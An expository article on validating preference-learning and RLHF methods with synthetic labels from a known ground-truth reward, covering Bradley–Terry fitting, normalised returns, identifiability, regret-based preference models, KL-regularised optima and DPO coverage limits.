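# Testing preference learning on synthetic labels from a known reward before collecting human labels

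## What the test is and why it comes before human labels

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person says which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and a system learns how to behave from many such answers. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a tidy table or a helpful reply. Its best-known use is fine-tuning large language models, which *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes as arguably its most consequential application.

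Collecting comparisons from people takes time and money, and a method can go wrong at many points between the comparisons and the final behaviour. Researchers therefore often try a method first on comparisons that a program computes. They write down a reward, a numerical statement of the goal, and the program answers every comparison according to it. They hide the reward from the learning algorithm and check whether the algorithm learns the behaviour with the highest reward.

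### Rewards, policies and preferences

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation and takes an action, which leads to a new situation. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a whole run. A policy specifies the probability of each action in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. In preference learning, the algorithm has to estimate the reward function, which the designer supplies in ordinary reinforcement learning.

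Whole runs are long, so people usually compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this approach up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and could pick one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. Each answer is a label on a pair of segments.

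To get from labels to a reward, the algorithm needs an assumption about how preferences arise, known as a preference model. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums of reward over segments 1 and 2. The model gives the probability that segment 1 wins:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability that segment 1 is preferred depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂. It is 0.5 when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

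The learner does not have R₁ and R₂. It starts with a guess at the reward, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, and computes from that guess a predicted probability P for every labelled pair. It then adjusts the parameters to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 beats 2) + μ₂ log P(2 beats 1) ]

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the labeller chose segment 1, then μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the labeller judged the segments equally good, both are 0.5. A confident prediction adds a lot to the loss if it is wrong and almost nothing if it is right. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the comparison is obvious.

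### The procedure

The test has six steps.

1. The researcher specifies a reward for every step the agent can take in some environment. This is the ground-truth reward.
2. The researcher computes the policy that is optimal under it, the known policy. In a small environment an exact method such as value iteration will do this, by working out repeatedly how much each state is worth given the states that can follow. In a large environment no exact method is practical, and the researcher trains a policy directly on the ground-truth reward instead. That true-reward policy then serves as the comparison.
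3. A program, the preference generator, compares pairs of segments under the ground-truth reward and issues synthetic labels. It can always favour the segment with the larger sum, or it can draw each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities.
4. The researcher hides the reward from the learner. This takes some care, because the environment can leak the goal. Christiano and colleagues altered their simulated robotics tasks for this reason.
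5. The learner fits a reward to the labels and looks for a policy that does well under the fitted reward.
6. The researcher scores that policy under the ground-truth reward.

The ground-truth reward generates the preference labels at the start and scores the trained agent at the end, and the learner has no access to it in between. Christiano and colleagues justify this scoring by arguing that if a reward function generates the preferences, meaning that the segment with the larger total reward always wins, then an agent that has learned from those preferences should earn a high total reward under the same function.

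Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, since one environment may pay out in units and another in thousands. Researchers therefore rescale them. Write V for the expected return of the learned policy, V_random for that of a policy that picks actions at random, and V_best for that of the optimal policy:

normalised return = (V − V_random) / (V_best − V_random)

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people, reports results on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues count anything above 0.9 as near optimal. In the strict sense, recovery means reaching the known policy or another of equal value.

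### An example with three actions

For example, an environment might have a single decision and three actions, A, B and C, with ground-truth rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Each segment is one action. The known policy always picks C and earns 2, while random choice earns 1 on average. A policy's normalised return is therefore its reward minus 1. Always picking C scores 1, always picking B scores 0, and always picking A scores −1.

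A generator that follows the Bradley–Terry model labels C as better than B with probability 0.731, because their rewards differ by one point. The probability is the same for B over A, and it rises to 0.881 for C over A, where the difference is two points. (With the 10% allowance for random answers, the two probabilities fall to 0.708 and 0.843.) Even without that allowance, a correctly working generator will favour the worse action in about 27 of every 100 labels comparing B and C. A learner that sees only one label per pair will therefore often get the order wrong by chance alone.

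Suppose labels are plentiful and spread evenly across the three pairs. For each of five rewards that a learner might produce, the table gives the average loss per label (in natural logarithms), the action that maximises the reward, and the normalised return of the resulting policy.

| Learned rewards for A, B, C | Average loss | Action chosen | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.510 | C | 1 |
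| 7, 8, 9 | 0.510 | C | 1 |
| 0, 1.6, 1.5 | 0.571 | B | 0 |
| 0, 0.1, 5 | 0.866 | C | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.693 | random | 0 |

Even the true reward has a loss of 0.510, because the labels are noisy. The loss depends on every difference between rewards, so adding 7 to all of them changes nothing. The policy here depends only on which of the three rewards is largest. The rewards 0, 1.6 and 1.5 fit the labels much better than all zeros, but the policy they produce is no better than random choice. The rewards 0, 0.1 and 5 fit worse than all zeros but still produce the optimal policy.

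With this many labels, a learner that minimised the loss properly would end at 0, 1, 2 or at those values with the same constant added to each. The two odd cases represent learners that stopped too early, used an unsuitable network or contained a bug. These failures happen in practice, so the test scores the policy as well as the fit.

### Why the test comes first

If a team skips the test, pays for human labels and trains a policy that behaves badly, the problem could have several causes. The labellers may have misread the task or lost concentration. They may have judged segments by something other than the sum of rewards, in which case the preference model is wrong. The network may have fitted the labels poorly, or the reinforcement learning algorithm may have failed to find a good policy for a sound fitted reward. There may also be a bug. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying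 Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a trained policy's score cannot distinguish a reward that misrepresents what users want from a failure to optimise that reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) makes the same criticism of judging a reward by watching what the trained policy does.

When reward learning fails, a bug or a small coding choice may well be the cause. Freire and colleagues tested two implementations of the same algorithm, which learns a reward from demonstrations, on a task where the agent has to trace a parabola. One implementation came close to expert performance and the other did worse than random. If the demonstrations had come from people of unknown skill, it would have been natural to blame them for the poor result.

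With human labels, there is usually no true reward to check these explanations against. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers instead train a policy on the learned reward and have people judge the results. Human approval is then used for both training and evaluation, so errors in the two are correlated. If labellers favour behaviour that merely looks right, they will probably favour it again when they judge the finished policy.

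Synthetic labels take away much of this ambiguity. The researcher knows how every label arose and can make the learner's preference model match the generator exactly. The optimiser can also have a run of its own on the ground-truth reward. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks from human labels, from a program that always favoured the segment with the higher true reward, and from the true reward itself. Runs like these narrow down the location of a fault:

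- If the agent trained on the true reward does badly, the optimiser or the environment needs work, and better labels will not help.
- If that agent does well and the agent trained on synthetic labels does badly, the trouble lies in the choice of segments, the number of labels or the reward fit.
- If both do well and the agent trained on human labels does badly, suspicion falls on the labels or on the model of how people produce them.

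The separation is imperfect because a learned reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it, and an optimiser that works with a fixed reward may fail with a changing one. Christiano and colleagues chose their optimisers with this in mind.

Freire and colleagues used this kind of test to isolate and treat a fault without collecting any human labels. They ran an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method on labels computed from the ground-truth reward, and its results varied widely between random seeds. They suspected the way the method chooses segments to compare, whereas with human labels anyone would have suspected inconsistent labellers. The segments come from the current policy, which is itself training on the current estimate of the reward. If the policy reaches a very good state that no comparison has covered, the predicted reward there is arbitrary and probably lower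 than that of some decent, familiar state. Training then steers the policy away, and the learner never gets the comparisons that would correct the prediction. When Freire and colleagues made the policy take a random action 10% of the time while gathering segments, the results were the most stable of all the variants they tried.

Human labels also take time and money to collect, which is another reason to test on synthetic labels first. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds on an average query, and each experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, while the synthetic labeller answered immediately. To get careful labels on a grid-world driving task, Knox and colleagues had to teach each participant the task through instructions and practice episodes, collect 40 to 50 preferences from each, test their understanding and discard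 the data of those who had not understood. They ended with 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Such labels can be reused after a bug fix if the segments were chosen in advance. If the segments come from the policy during training, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, the old labels apply to the faulty version's behaviour, and the team may have to pay for new ones.

If a method cannot find the right policy from synthetic labels, that is strong evidence, but not proof, that it will fail with human labels too. Synthetic labels contain no errors from fatigue and can follow exactly the rule that the learner assumes, but human labels are sometimes more helpful. On some tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback led to better policies than training on the true reward did, and they suggest that people may in effect reward useful steps along the way. A failure can also come from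 the design of the test, because some label generators discard information that the learner would need even with unlimited labels (an identifiability problem). The researcher therefore needs to find out whether the method or the test is at fault before spending money on labellers. Knox and colleagues first measured how well each preference model could perform if people followed it perfectly, then turned to their human data.

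Passing this test proves less than failing it, because a policy can look right even when the learned reward has not captured the goal. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports learned rewards that could not train a new policy from scratch. Researchers may miss this defect if they look only at the policy trained alongside the reward. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a related problem in robotics, with rewards that a model computes from camera images. Such a reward can separate successes from failures, and the robot's success rate can rise during training, while the robot also acts on the wrong object more often. Most of the untrained policy's failures make little progress and score low. Handling the wrong object looks like progress and scores higher, so training turns some of the harmless failures into confident mistakes, which a single average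 score can hide.

A method that passes on synthetic labels may also still fail with people. Christiano and colleagues raised this doubt about a 2012 method by Wilson and co-authors, which had learned only from feedback drawn from its own statistical model. Passing the test is not sufficient reason to trust a method, but one should not trust a method that fails it until the failure is explained.

### The objection that people are not reward functions

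One possible objection is that the test measures the wrong thing, because people do not carry a table of rewards in their heads and add up the entries. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) make the most direct case in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*. Their title refers to a family of choice rules, including Bradley–Terry, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. They consider such models too simple and argue that a model of human feedback must be personal, contextual and dynamic, because people differ from one another, respond to circumstances and change over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a formal justification for the Boltzmann rule from the principle of maximum entropy, which says roughly that one should assume no more structure than one has grounds for, but it acknowledges that people are probably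 not fully rational in the way the rule requires.

The criticism of the model seems right, and it limits what a pass can predict. It does much less damage to the case for testing first. The test checks a conditional claim: if preferences came from this reward by this rule, the method would find the right policy. Nobody has to believe that people satisfy the "if" in order to be worried when the claim turns out false. A method that cannot learn from a simple, consistent labeller will not usually be rescued by labellers who are moody and disagree with each other. (The exceptions are those already mentioned, where people supply information that the generator leaves out.)

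Lindner and El-Assady want more realistic human models for designing and evaluating algorithms, which amounts to a call for better generators. The six steps don't require the Bradley–Terry rule, so a researcher can use a generator that makes systematic mistakes without changing the rest of the procedure.

A known reward is also the natural setting for testing a model of human behavior. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a model allowing for systematic human error, points out that if a model cannot explain what people do even when the researcher knows their reward, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from their behavior. Knox and colleagues ran this kind of test with their driving task. They taught participants the reward as sums of money, then compared the participants' choices with what each preference model predicted from that reward.

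The objection still applies to tuning. A team that keeps adjusting its method until it passes the test with one label generator may end up with a method that works only on that generator's labels.

### The precedent in cognitive modelling

Psychologists and neuroscientists routinely run a similar check, called parameter recovery. They fit mathematical models to people's choices and treat the fitted parameters as measurements of things like how fast a person learns. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) recommend simulating choices from a model with known parameter values, fitting the model to those choices, and comparing the fitted values with the true ones. If the two correlate weakly or differ systematically, either the code has a bug, which Wilson and Collins call fairly likely from their own experience, or the experiment is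 too small to estimate the model.

Wilson and Collins's example uses two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. A simulated player makes 1,000 choices. The learning rate controls how far each payout shifts the player's estimate of a machine, and the inverse temperature controls how consistently the player picks the machine with the higher estimate. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with new values of both parameters, and fitting recovered those values fairly well overall. The fitted values of both were less accurate when the inverse temperature was below 1 or above 10.

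Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, recommend simulating before a new study begins, because researchers know the true parameter values only in simulated data. They note that there is no firm threshold for sufficient recovery, and acknowledge that most studies, including their own, did not routinely run this check until a few years earlier. It has since become ordinary practice. Before analysing their human participants' choices, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, simulated 200 players of their task and confirmed that they could recover the parameters. Results are typically reported as correlations between true and recovered values. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 for two parameters.

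Recovering known values from simulated data can also help diagnose the cause of a result. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, studied why people's results on a test of implicit racial bias change from one sitting to the next. They used recovery from simulated data to judge how reliably each parameter could be measured. Where a parameter recovered well and people's values still changed, they read the change as real. Similarly, if an algorithm passes on synthetic labels but later fails on human ones, there is more reason to suspect the human data than the algorithm. The check is needed even when results look plausible. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, which covers models that combine brain recordings with choices, warns that a fitting procedure can give realistic results and still fail to recover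 the values behind simulated data. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the process that produces human behaviour is likely to be more complicated than any model of it.

Policy recovery differs from this precedent because it compares policies rather than fitted numbers. A psychologist wants the numbers themselves, so a constant error in them is a failure. In preference learning, many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. The learned rewards 7, 8 and 9 in the three-action example are all off by 7, but the policy is perfect. Correlation with the true rewards is also a poor guide to the quality of the policy. The rewards 0, 1.6 and 1.5 have a correlation of 0.84 and produce a worthless policy, while 0, 0.1 and 5 have a correlation of 0.87 and produce the optimal one. Policy recovery also has an extra stage, in which the learner turns its fitted reward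 into behaviour, and that stage can fail even when the fit is good.

In another respect, policy recovery is the weaker check. A learner that assigned rewards of 1, 0 and 5 to A, B and C would pick C and score a perfect 1. If C became unavailable, it would pick A, the worst of the three actions. The original score would not have revealed this error because it didn't depend on how the learner ranked A and B. Gleave and colleagues point out more generally that a reward may encourage very different behaviour in even a slightly different environment. A team that plans to reuse a learned reward elsewhere should therefore also train new policies on it in altered environments and score those policies under the ground-truth reward.

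## Theory: what unlimited preferences can and cannot reveal

When a learner misses the known policy, fixing bugs and generating more labels will not always help, because two different rewards can produce exactly the same labels but call for different behaviour. Even a faultless learner cannot tell such rewards apart, so whether it passes depends on which one it happens to learn. A researcher can check a test problem for this defect beforehand by asking whether unlimited labels would determine the optimal policy.

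### Identifiability

Knox and colleagues formalize this question. A preference model labels every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, infinitely many times each. A learner then searches all combinations of reward and discount factor for those with the lowest cross-entropy loss, using the same preference model that generated the labels. (The discount factor, γ, is at most 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one received now.) The preference model is identifiable if every combination with the lowest loss has the same optimal policies as the ground truth, for any segment length and any ground-truth reward.

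Identifiability depends only on the generator. Its definition assumes complete data, a perfect fit and a learner with the right preference model, so if identifiability fails, no algorithm can guarantee recovery of the true reward. Some runs may still pass by luck, perhaps because the network's starting weights lead it to the right one of two rewards that fit the preferences equally well. The result may then change with the random seed.

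Comparing the losses of the ground-truth reward and the learned reward on a large set of fresh labels helps to diagnose a failed run. If the losses match but the exact optimal policy for the learned reward is still wrong, the fitting code worked correctly and the labels were insufficient.

### Summed reward and regret

The preference model in the previous section compares segments by their summed rewards, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. If two segments have partial returns R₁ and R₂, segment 1 is preferred with probability logistic(R₁ − R₂), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

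Knox and colleagues propose comparing segments by their regret instead, meaning how far the actions in them depart from optimal ones. Write V\*(s) for the expected return from state s onwards under an optimal policy, and Q\*(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then:

regret(segment) = Σ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

P(1 beats 2) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

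A segment's regret is a sum over its steps, in which each term is zero if the action was optimal and positive otherwise. In a deterministic environment, the intermediate values cancel and the regret becomes V\*(start) − [R + V\*(end)], where R is the segment's summed reward.

Consider a maze in which every step costs 1 point and the agent starts ten steps from the exit. One segment takes two steps towards the exit and another takes two steps away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so the partial-return model gives each an even chance of being preferred. The regret of the first segment is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and the regret of the second is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the first segment a 0.982 probability of being preferred.

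The two models agree in one special case, where transitions are deterministic, both segments start in the same state, and both run until the episode ends. The starting values then cancel and the final values are zero, so only the summed rewards remain. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also describes this case.

*SP3O* (2026), which proposes a model between the two, objects that the regret model assumes evaluators know, or can estimate, how good each action is in the long run. This is a strong assumption about people, but it is easy to satisfy in a small synthetic test, because the researcher has to compute the optimal values anyway to obtain the known policy. However, labels generated from regret already encode the solution to the planning problem, so the learner does not have to work out long-run consequences from rewards alone.

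### Why regret labels determine the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. Their proof depends on regret having a fixed minimum of zero, which only segments made up entirely of optimal actions reach.

With unlimited labels on every pair, a learned reward that attains the lowest possible loss must imply the same preference probability as the ground-truth reward for every pair. A segment preferred with probability above 0.5 has lower regret, so the two rewards rank all segments in the same order. The segments at the top of that order have zero regret under both rewards. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, since a segment can begin with that action and continue optimally. No suboptimal action appears in any of them. The top segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, and a policy that takes only those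 actions is optimal.

The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it holds without noise and with noise that doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related positive result for labels that compare single actions in the same state. If those labels follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to long-run action values, minimising the preference loss produces the optimal policy for an objective that also rewards randomness in behaviour. In both results, the labels reflect what happens after the compared segment or action, which a sum of the rewards within it leaves out.

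### Where summed rewards are not enough

Knox and colleagues show that partial return can fail in three settings. In the simplest, a noiseless generator always labels the outcome with the larger sum of rewards as preferred. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that pays +11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were +9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. The labels are the same in both cases, because the win ranks above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so a learner can fit every label and still choose the wrong action.

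*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats a noiseless label as a constraint that keeps only the rewards under which the winning segment's return is at least as large as the other's. Together, all the labels leave a set of possible rewards, which in the gamble includes prizes of both +11 and +9. The paper also considers labels that compare the expected returns of two policies. One such label, comparing "always gamble" with "always play safe", would distinguish the two prizes. Regret labels would also distinguish them, because with a prize of +11 both outcomes of the gamble have zero regret and beat the safe outcome, while with a prize of +9 the safe outcome beats both.

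Bradley–Terry noise also resolves the ambiguity in principle, because the rate of "wrong" labels depends on the size of the reward difference. But in this example, the safe outcome beats a win of +11 about once in 60,000 labels and a win of +9 about once in 8,100, so a test with a few thousand labels would probably contain neither event. Dividing all the rewards by ten leaves the optimal action unchanged and lowers the probability that the win is preferred to 0.750 and 0.711 respectively, which a few thousand labels can distinguish. A problem that is identifiable in theory can therefore require too many labels to solve in practice if the rewards are large compared with the noise.

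Chance outcomes cause a related difficulty for methods that compare policies by how often their runs win, without estimating a reward. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) constructs a case in which the policy with the slightly higher expected return loses more than half of its comparisons. This can happen when the better policy usually does a little worse than the other but occasionally does much better.

The failure with noiseless labels can also occur in a deterministic environment. Suppose one route ends the episode in a single step with a reward of −10, and another takes two steps with a reward of −4 each. The longer route is better, with a total of −8. If each of its steps gave −6 instead, its total would be −12 and it would be worse. A generator that compares single steps always ranks a reward of −4 or −6 above −10, so it produces the same labels in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to build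 such an environment for any fixed segment length.

Their second setting is more troublesome because noise does not help. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises the sum of a segment with L steps by cL. If both segments have the same length, the difference between their sums stays the same, so the preference probabilities do not change either. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because every policy gains the same amount, but it may reverse the task when episodes can end early. In the maze, adding 2 to each step changes the reward per step from -1 to 1, and the best policy is then never to leave. Knox and colleagues had this problem in their own experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length.

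In the third setting, each segment is a single step and the learner does not know the discount factor. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives only a reward of 2 on the next step. The delayed reward is worth 1.8 if γ = 0.9, so waiting is better, but only 0.8 if γ = 0.4, so the immediate reward is better. The labels are the same for both values of γ because single-step segments contain no discounted rewards. Giving the learner the discount factor along with the labels resolves the ambiguity. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on fine-tuning language models uses segments of length one. However, if the whole reply counts as one action and nothing follows it, there is no later reward to discount, so the ambiguity does no harm.

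### Which changes to the reward matter

These failures raise the general question of which changes to a reward leave the labels the same and which leave the optimal policy the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) answers it for a range of data sources. A data source is sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. When finding an optimal policy, ambiguity about the reward is harmless if it never affects which actions are best.

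Skalse and colleagues show that a new reward r′ preserves the optimal policies exactly when one can assign a value Ψ(s) to each state so that, for every action,

E[ r′(s, a, s′) + γ Ψ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality only for the actions that were optimal under the original reward. Here s′ is the next state, and E denotes the average over where the action may lead. The condition fixes which actions must tie for best and leaves the others free to be worse by any amount. In the three-action example from the previous section, rewards of −100, 1.9 and 2 for A, B and C satisfy it as well as 0, 1 and 2 do.

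Labels with Bradley–Terry noise constrain the reward much more tightly. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the comparisons cover all possible segments, unlimited labels determine the reward of every transition that can occur. They allow segments of different lengths, including an empty one with a return of zero. Comparing a single step with an empty segment shows how that step's reward compares with zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the label probabilities. Knox and colleagues compare only segments of equal length, so an added constant can leave the label probabilities unchanged. A researcher can therefore remove the ambiguity from a synthetic test by mixing segment lengths. Including segments that run past the end of an episode should also work, provided the learner fixes the reward after the end at zero.

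Labels that compare only whole runs from the start also cannot reveal whether the reward has been changed by potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with Φ zero in final states and equal across starting states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the additions cancel except for the starting value, which is the same for every run. For example, with γ = 1, shaping can change the rewards of a two-step run from 0 and 10 to 5 and 5. It never changes which policies are optimal. The table compares potential shaping with three other changes.

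| Change to the reward | Labels with Bradley–Terry noise | Noiseless labels | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Change | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Potential shaping, when labels compare whole runs | Stay the same | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Change the prize in the gamble from +11 to +9 | Change | Stay the same | Change |
| Add a constant, when segments have equal length and episodes do not | Stay the same | Stay the same | Can change |

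The ambiguity in the first two rows is harmless, since a learner with doubled or reshaped rewards still has the right policy. In the last two rows, a learner can match its labels exactly and still act wrongly.

Noisy labels are more informative than noiseless ones because the frequency of errors shows how large the differences in reward are, whereas a noiseless ranking shows only the order of the options. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. They conclude that most of the data sources they study are good enough for finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment, with the notable exception of noiseless comparisons in stochastic environments.

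The choice of generator also matters if the researcher wants to reuse the reward in another environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on the next state, data that depend only on long-run action values leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ. Regret labels depend only on these values. In the gamble, a learned reward of −11 for winning and +12 for losing averages 0.5, as the true reward does, and produces the same regret labels. If the chance of winning rose to 90%, the gamble would be worth 8.9 under the true reward but −8.7 under the learned one. Regret labels are therefore enough to find the optimal policy in the original environment, but the learned reward can be badly wrong when the odds change. Noisy labels on summed rewards avoid this problem when they determine the reward of each outcome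 separately, as they can.

### The optimum near a starting policy

So far the optimal policy has depended only on which actions are best. Fine-tuning a language model usually has a different objective, because developers also want the model to stay close to the policy it started from, π_ref. They subtract a penalty for moving away, with a weight β that sets how much the distance counts. For a single prompt with possible responses y, the objective is:

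J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. To find the best policy, define

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)  and  π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms of the second definition gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective leaves

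J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π\*(y) ]

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The unique optimum is therefore π\*, where π\*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

In the three-action example, with a uniform start and β = 1, the weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(2) = 7.389. Dividing by their total of 11.107 gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 for A, B and C. This policy has an average reward of 1.575 and a penalty of 0.266, which leaves 1.309. Always picking C has a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.099, which leaves 0.901, less than the starting policy's 1.000. The known policy is therefore no longer to always pick C. Its normalised return is now 0.575, and a learner that scored 1 on that scale would have moved much too far from the start.

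The optimum now depends on the sizes of the differences between rewards as well as their order. Rewards of 7, 8 and 9 give the same policy as 0, 1 and 2, because a constant added to every reward cancels. Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 changes the probabilities to 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. Scaling the rewards doesn't affect an ordinary optimal policy, but it changes this one unless β changes with it.

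Bradley–Terry labels supply exactly the information this optimum requires. The log-odds of each preference equal the difference between two rewards, and those differences determine π\*. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, accordingly treat learning the target policy as equivalent to learning the true preference probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used fine-tuning method, relies on the same link. It writes the reward difference in terms of the policy and trains the policy to predict the labels:

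P(y₁ beats y₂) = logistic( β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] )

The unknown Z cancels, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, note that adding an offset b(x), which can differ between prompts, to the rewards of all responses to prompt x leaves every preference unchanged. The best policy does not change either, since the offset cancels within each prompt. The offset does matter if the goal includes an absolute requirement, such as an average safety reward of at least 5, because comparing responses to the same prompt cannot determine the reward's zero point. They suggest that a requirement relative to the starting policy would avoid dependence on the offset, though it is a different requirement.

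Ambiguity also grows when the reward has several parts. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the labeller call two options incomparable when each is better in some respect, such as speed or safety. The utilities behind the labels are then ambiguous by more than an added constant, and there is generally no single best policy to recover, whereas the ordinary test assumes one reward and one optimum.

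### When a policy has to make trade-offs between prompts

Noiseless labels do not determine the sizes of reward differences, so they cannot determine π\* even in the three-action example. The same limitation can matter without any penalty if the policy cannot choose its behaviour separately for each prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. The first gives slightly better answers to two of them, a gain of 0.2 each, and the second corrects a dangerous medical error on the other, a gain of 100. Counting wins favours the first model, although the second has the higher total reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only "this one is better" labels can always choose the best model from whatever set is feasible.

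*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) quantifies the loss. It treats fine-tuning as choosing which of m strategies a model should apply to each query, and assumes that the model cannot recognise every query individually. Even with unlimited noiseless labels, for any algorithm there is some objective on which the best achievable model outperforms the algorithm's result by a factor of order √m. The problem resembles the gamble, with variation across queries in place of chance. A strategy can have the highest average value even if it is only second best on every query.

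Noise can again supply the missing information, but only if its form is known. Zhao and colleagues accept earlier positive results for the usual exponential version of Bradley–Terry, but they also consider a version in which an option's chance of winning is its utility divided by the sum of both utilities. Multiplying both utilities by ten does not change that chance, so the labels contain no information about which queries matter most, and the possible loss rises to a factor of order m.

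Whitfill and Slocum add the practical objection that real datasets usually contain one label per pair, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. The objection is weaker for a learner that shares one reward function across many similar pairs, since it can estimate preference strength from all of them together. It is strongest for one-sided pairs. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous advice may both win nearly 100% of the time, so the labels barely distinguish a small difference from an enormous one. A synthetic generator can label the same pair as often as the researcher likes, so this limitation is easy to avoid in a test but may return with human data.

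### What the comparisons have to cover

Knox and colleagues' definition includes every possible pair, but no dataset of language-model responses can. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Bradley–Terry and DPO identify reward differences only on the comparisons that the data cover. In the three-action example, labels on A against B and B against C are enough to identify all three differences, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two. Any number of labels on A against B alone would leave the reward of C unconstrained.

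When the starting policy supplies the responses to compare, it determines which responses the labels cover. Suppose it picks A and B equally often and never picks C, so the labels give no information about whether C is excellent or terrible. With β = 1, the optimal policy picks A 26.9% of the time, B 73.1% and C 0%. But a policy that picks A 1% of the time, B 2.7% and C 96.3% has almost the same ratio between A and B, so its DPO loss is about the same.

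*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is a general weakness of DPO and similar methods. To guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, these methods need global coverage, meaning that there is a finite limit on how many times more likely any policy can make a response than the starting policy does. Methods that fit a reward and then sample from the current policy need such a limit only for policies within a bounded KL divergence of the starting policy. They measure the KL penalty on the current policy's own samples, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy samples a response that the starting policy rarely produces. If DPO fails on a badly covered test problem, the cause may therefore be this known limitation rather than a bug in the code.

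A response with positive probability can still be too rare to learn much about from a finite dataset. Kim and colleagues quantify this for policies that are linear in known features. In the worst case, a method that learns only from pairs drawn from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² labels to reduce its error to ε, where C now measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target. If the method instead draws each new batch from its latest policy, and the batches are large enough, it needs only on the order of C log(1/ε) labels, because each improvement in the policy makes the next comparisons more informative.

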